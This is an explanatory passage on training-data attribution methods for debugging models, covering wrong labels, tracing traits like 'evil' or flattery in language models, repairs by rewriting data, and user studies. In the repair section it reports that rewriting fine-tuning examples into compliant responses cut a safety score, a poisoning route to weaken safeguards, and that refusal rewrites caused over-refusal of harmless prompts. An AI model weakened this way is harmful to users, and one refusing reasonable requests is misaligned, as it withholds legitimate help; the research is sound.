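Koh and Liang created a case of missing data using a logistic regression trained on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of these had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, which left three returns among four children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The problem was not apparent from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one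 for being a child. But when they traced the prediction for one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. Three of the four made the prediction for that child worse, but all their labels were correct, so the repair is to add more children to the training data rather than delete these.

A fault may also have nothing to do with the training data. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by whether they arise in the data, the model or the input at test time. A software bug can reset some of a network's weights, and a hospital may process new scans differently from old ones. A ranking of training examples will still put one of them first, and someone who expects that example to be the cause will probably notice something odd about it.

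### Finding wrong labels

A search for wrong labels can start without a wrong prediction, by using each training example as its own query. This gives its self-influence, an estimate of how much the loss on the example would rise if someone removed it and retrained:

$$I(z_i, z_i) \approx \frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that other examples usually support a correct label, whereas a model has to adjust more to fit a wrong one. In the ridge regression with two correct examples at $(1, 0)$ and a wrong label at $(0, 1)$, the mislabelled example has a self-influence of 0.125, compared with 0.037 for each correct example.

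However, if the label at $(0, 1)$ were right, its self-influence would still be 0.125, because the score is high when the example stands alone. A query with a trusted label can distinguish a wrong label from a right one. For a query at $(0, 1)$ with the label +1, the training example scores −0.375 if its own label is wrong and +0.125 if it is right.

Koh and Liang tested self-influence on a spam filter trained on 4,147 emails. They flipped 10% of the labels, then simulated a person checking the emails in a given order and correcting any wrong labels. Over 40 repeats, checking in order of self-influence found the flipped labels sooner than checking at random or starting with the highest training loss. The comparison with loss matters most because loss can be computed without gradients or curvature.

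Later results are harder to judge when they lack that baseline. Bae and colleagues found over 80% of the wrong labels in a set of handwritten digits by checking the top-ranked 20% of examples, but they compared this only with random checking, which would find about 20%. The kind of error also matters. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which introduced TracIn, changed the labels of 10% of its examples to the highest-scoring wrong label. Such errors are probably closer to human mistakes than random label changes are.

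The choice of attribution method often makes little difference. *Integrated Influence* (2025) reports similar results for every method it tried on digits and on CIFAR-10. On digits with 20% wrong labels, *f-INE* (2025) reports that its own method matched TracIn but beat influence functions by 3.83% and TRAK by 13.85%. The quantity traced can matter more. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) ran TracIn on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels and ranked the training examples by influence. Of the top 10% of examples, 54% were mislabeled when it traced the loss on trusted examples, and 83% when it traced the logit of the target label. The model also matters. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) found more of the errors after adjusting the model's probabilities to match how often it is right.

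Self-influence can miss errors as well. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) points out that self-influence, when computed with gradient methods, mainly measures the size of an example's gradient, which can be smaller for a wrong label than for a correct one. This could happen when a network has memorised the wrong label and has no loss left to reduce. Heat maps are no better at finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of the same training images from networks trained with the right and the wrong label, and the maps looked much alike with every method.

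Deleting the top of a self-influence list without reading it can remove correctly labeled examples that contradict a shortcut. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) uses the same score to find such examples. If nearly every training image of a sheep had a red square, the few without one would score high, as mislabeled images do, and deleting them would strengthen the shortcut.

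### Tracing an unwanted trait

In language models, the training examples people most want to find are often harmful rather than mislabelled. *DATE-LM* (2025), an attribution benchmark, scores methods on how well they detect unsafe training data, where 1 is a perfect score. On a 1-billion-parameter model, five gradient methods all scored at least 0.999 on the JailBreakBench dataset but only 0.084 to 0.216 on the ToxicChat dataset. The choice of query mattered just as much. Tracing the model's own unsafe responses instead of the reference answers lowered the gradient dot product's score from 0.999 to 0.004 on JailBreakBench but raised it from 0.084 to 0.210 on ToxicChat.

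A trait such as malice is harder to trace than a fact, because no single response defines it. Kowal and colleagues describe a model that answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon and remarks about identity checks, privacy and free speech. When they grouped its training examples by topic, influence functions gave the most weight to topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food, which relate more to the remarks than to the malice.

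Their method, Concept Influence, replaces the query's loss with the strength of the trait inside the model. Let $a(x)$ be the activations, the list of numbers that one layer computes for a text $x$, and let $v$ be a direction among those numbers that tracks the trait. One way to find $v$ is to train a linear classifier, called a probe, to separate the activations of responses that show the trait from those of responses that do not. The strength of the trait is $v \cdot a(x)$, and the score of a training example is

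$$C(z_i) = -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta\bigl(v \cdot a(x_q)\bigr)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

The paper's formula omits the minus sign. With it included, a positive score means that the example strengthens the trait. For the revenge question, this method gave the most weight to topics such as oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Two cheaper methods leave out both the curvature and the parameter gradients. Projection Difference compares the training response $y_i$ with the response $y_i'$ that the model would have given before fine-tuning:

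$$v \cdot \bigl[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i')\bigr]$$

Vector Filter uses only $v \cdot a(x_i, y_i)$. Suppose a cruel joke in the training data has a strength of 5, but the original model would have told an equally cruel one. A piece of bad advice has a strength of 3, and the original model's reply would have had a strength of 0. Vector Filter ranks the joke higher. Projection Difference subtracts the strength of the original model's reply, so it gives the joke 0 and the advice 3. This is more sensible because the model learns nothing new from the joke. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference, 1,170 with Concept Influence and 1,161 with ordinary influence functions. The times for the last two, which are gradient methods, don't include preparing the curvature.

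Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the models on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics. They then removed the top-ranked examples, retrained, and had another language model score the models' answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. Every method lowered the scores in most settings, and Concept Influence did best on all four datasets with Qwen. Conversely, training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on all of them.

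The methods that need less computation did well when the harmful examples resembled the trait. When the examples did not, as with the mathematical mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. Projection Difference, which does not use gradients, did best on flattery, beating Concept Influence on the opinions and the medical advice.

Vector Filter, which takes the least compute, worked best on OpenAssistant, a real dataset. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. This reduction of 1.5 points out of 100 is small, and some of it probably comes from training on less data, since "evil" scores generally rose with the amount of data.

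Having another language model read the data is an obvious alternative to all of these methods. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and fine-tuned a model on the mixture. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

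| Method for choosing the 6,000 examples | Share of the harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Change in activations during fine-tuning | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

EK-FAC removed more of the harmful examples than the activation method did but reduced misalignment much less, so it evidently missed some that mattered. The judge's task was easy because anyone can recognise risky financial advice by reading it. The judge was also the most expensive method, followed by EK-FAC, with the probe far less expensive than either. When the harmful examples are recognisable, reading them or using a probe is therefore the better first choice. Gradients are worth the expense mainly when the examples look harmless.

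### Traits that the examples did not teach

Rosser and Lee's main experiment went much worse. They ran a shortened fine-tuning of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 25,000 examples and picked seven habits the model showed afterwards, such as using bold type, giving balanced "both sides" answers and telling people that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples for each habit with probes, activations, EK-FAC and a judge, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For nearly every habit except refusing harmful requests, removing these examples had no more effect than removing random ones.

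About 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model use such wording less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the model's use of bold type either. Even fine-tuning on coding problems alone brought out most of the habits.

Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned these habits in an earlier stage of training, which included conversations with an assistant. Fine-tuning would then only have made it act as an assistant more consistently. Two results support this. Making the original model begin its reasoning with "Okay," moved it towards the fine-tuned model's behaviour on most habits, and closed the gap on some. Filtering also worked somewhat better when they started from a checkpoint before the earlier stage. The fine-tuning data did teach the model to refuse,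 however, since neither the "Okay," nor coding problems alone increased refusals, but adding the top-ranked quarter of the documents did.

The model from the shortened training gave usable answers to only 49% of the test questions, compared with 98% for the released model, so the exact results may not carry over to a full training run. Testing the model from before fine-tuning is still useful for debugging, because it takes little effort and can prevent a long search through the wrong dataset.

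### Choosing a repair

Deleting a bad example is the simplest repair but often not the best. In the ridge regression with the wrong label, deleting the example moved the prediction from −0.5 to 0, while correcting the label moved it to +0.5, closer to the true value of +1. Halving the example's weight moves the prediction only to −0.33. If the wrong example stays unchanged, reaching +0.5 takes four new correct examples at the same point.

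Correcting a wrong label is therefore the natural repair. Adding new data is better for missing cases and shortcuts, where the existing examples are correct and deleting them would leave even fewer. If every photograph of a sheep has a red square, deleting the photographs with squares deletes all the sheep. Another option is to erase the squares, which changes what the model learns from the photographs without losing any of them.

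The equivalent for a language model is to keep the question and rewrite the response. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this with deleting the same examples and with doubling their weight. They tried to get four open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, to respond more often that a question has no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning data by its influence on 300 such responses and selected equal numbers of supposedly helpful and harmful examples. They usually changed 2.5% of the data, then retrained from the same starting model with the data in the same order.

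Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the responses with admissions of ignorance made all four models admit ignorance clearly more often, and replacing them with direct answers made such admissions less common. Rewriting random examples had a much smaller effect. One of the supposedly harmful examples asked whether two obscure pieces of music were similar, and the original response confidently compared them.

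Influence scores were good at choosing examples to rewrite but poor at choosing examples to reweight, which is odd because they estimate the effect of reweighting. This is probably because the ranking finds questions of the right kind whose responses still have room to change. When Luo and colleagues chose the questions that looked most unanswerable from the model's activations, rewriting the responses as admissions helped far less, probably because many already were admissions.

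They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using the largest model. Higher scores are better on both tests below, and all three targeted changes should strengthen refusals.

| Change to the training data | Harmful prompts (WJB-Harmful) | Harmless prompts (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.516 |
| Rewrite helpful examples as refusals | 0.880 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random examples as refusals | 0.795 | 0.504 |
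| Double the weight of helpful examples | 0.779 | 0.536 |
| Delete harmful examples | 0.784 | 0.516 |

Rewriting worked on the harmful prompts but halved the score on the harmless ones, because the model refused many reasonable requests. Testing only on harmful prompts would have missed this problem. The same method can also weaken a model's safeguards. Replacing the helpful examples' responses with compliant ones cut the score on HarmBench, another safety test, from 0.841 to 0.416, while doing the same to random examples cut it to 0.631. Anyone who can edit a small part of the fine-tuning data could use the ranking in this way.

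### Attribution against cheaper ways of choosing data

Developers could also use attribution before a fault appears, to choose training data for a new model. The position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) supports this use but sets a demanding test. Attribution should reveal a property of useful text that developers can look for in new data. Choosing data by that property should then beat less compute-intensive methods, such as a quality classifier, when both approaches get the same total compute, including the compute used to find the property. If attribution takes a tenth as much compute as training, the rival method should get that much extra compute for more text or more trials.

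Looking for a property is better than just reusing the ranking because a document's past influence is a poor guide to its future value. A model may have learned all it can from a document that was once very useful, while another document may become useful only after the model has learned something else. A document's apparent quality can also be misleading. Matlin and colleagues cite training runs in which unfiltered text began to give better results than filtered text after the filtered text had been repeated too many times.

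A 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues traced toxic output in a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the 10% of documents that scored highest for influence on this output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model's predictions of ordinary text 21% worse, as measured by perplexity. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. After separating these, Coalson and colleagues penalised only about 2% of the tokens during training and cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, with little loss of fluency. Penalising tokens chosen with the small model also reduced toxicity in models with up to 1 billion parameters.

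This is one of the better results for attribution as a repair tool. But the larger models trained on the same text, so the result doesn't show that the finding applies to new data. Matlin and colleagues also note that a classifier of toxic tokens that needs little compute might do as well, once the compute used by EK-FAC is counted. They report no experiments of their own. Their proposed standard for judging attribution seems right, and it is stricter than beating random removal, which is all that many studies attempt.

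### Whether people find faults better with these aids

In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images of birds against sky and dogs against bamboo. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it was 97% accurate on backgrounds alone, and most heat maps correctly highlighted the background. They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for dog breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predictions and one of three kinds of heat map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale.

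The median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. People were therefore suspicious of the shortcut, but some still recommended the model. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong, and the maps added little.

Someone debugging a real model often doesn't know which shortcut to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared known and unknown shortcuts using X-rays and dog photographs. They trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Heat maps usually showed the tag and the stripes when the query contained them, but did not reliably show the blur. The heat maps also highlighted the tag in models that ignored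 it, so a highlighted tag does not prove that a model relies on it.

In their user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale. The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings. Concept scores, from the TCAV method, measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that a person has named.

| Aid | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Normal model, warning |
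|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only concept scores led people to reject the faulty model, and only when those people had been given a warning. The table shows slightly better results for heat maps than that conclusion implies, since people who used them rated the faulty model a point lower than the normal one. People who used lists of influential examples gave both models the same rating. The graduate students in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' study had similar trouble with plain lists.

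Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) set an easier task in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asking people only to decide whether a prediction was right. They recruited 320 people online and showed each 30 test images with the network's answer and confidence. Some people also saw a heat map, and others saw the three training images from the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the test image. A third of the test images contained faint noise designed to fool the network.

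| Aid, besides the prediction and confidence | Correct decisions, everyday images | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heat map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday images, the nearest examples helped people most. Everyone saw a definition and three random images of the class before each question, so the benefit did not come only from showing what the class looks like. GradCAM helped no more than a map of the main object that did not depend on the classifier. On dog breeds, the nearest examples made people less accurate, probably because untrained people cannot tell similar breeds apart. Without the altered images, and with easy and hard cases in their natural proportions, the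 nearest examples gave the highest accuracy on dogs too, at 82.9%. A rule that accepted confident predictions got 81.1%.

Nearest examples also did better in a smaller test with 11 researchers. The six who saw them were correct 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw GradCAM. Nguyen and colleagues also found that standard automatic scores for heat maps barely predicted how much the maps helped people. Still, the nearest images can help someone notice that "lorikeet" is the wrong answer without revealing which training examples led the network to give it.

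User studies from 2026, such as the part-retrieval test in *DisParQ*, mostly measure whether people understand an explanation, not whether they can use it to find a fault. For now, the best evidence on debugging suggests that explanations help most when people already suspect a particular fault. Adebayo and colleagues advise these people to trace a query that contains the suspected cue and to explain the label that goes with it. Someone without a suspicion may do better to test the model first on data from another source, such as a different hospital, where the cue and the label no longer occur together, and then trace the queries it gets wrong.
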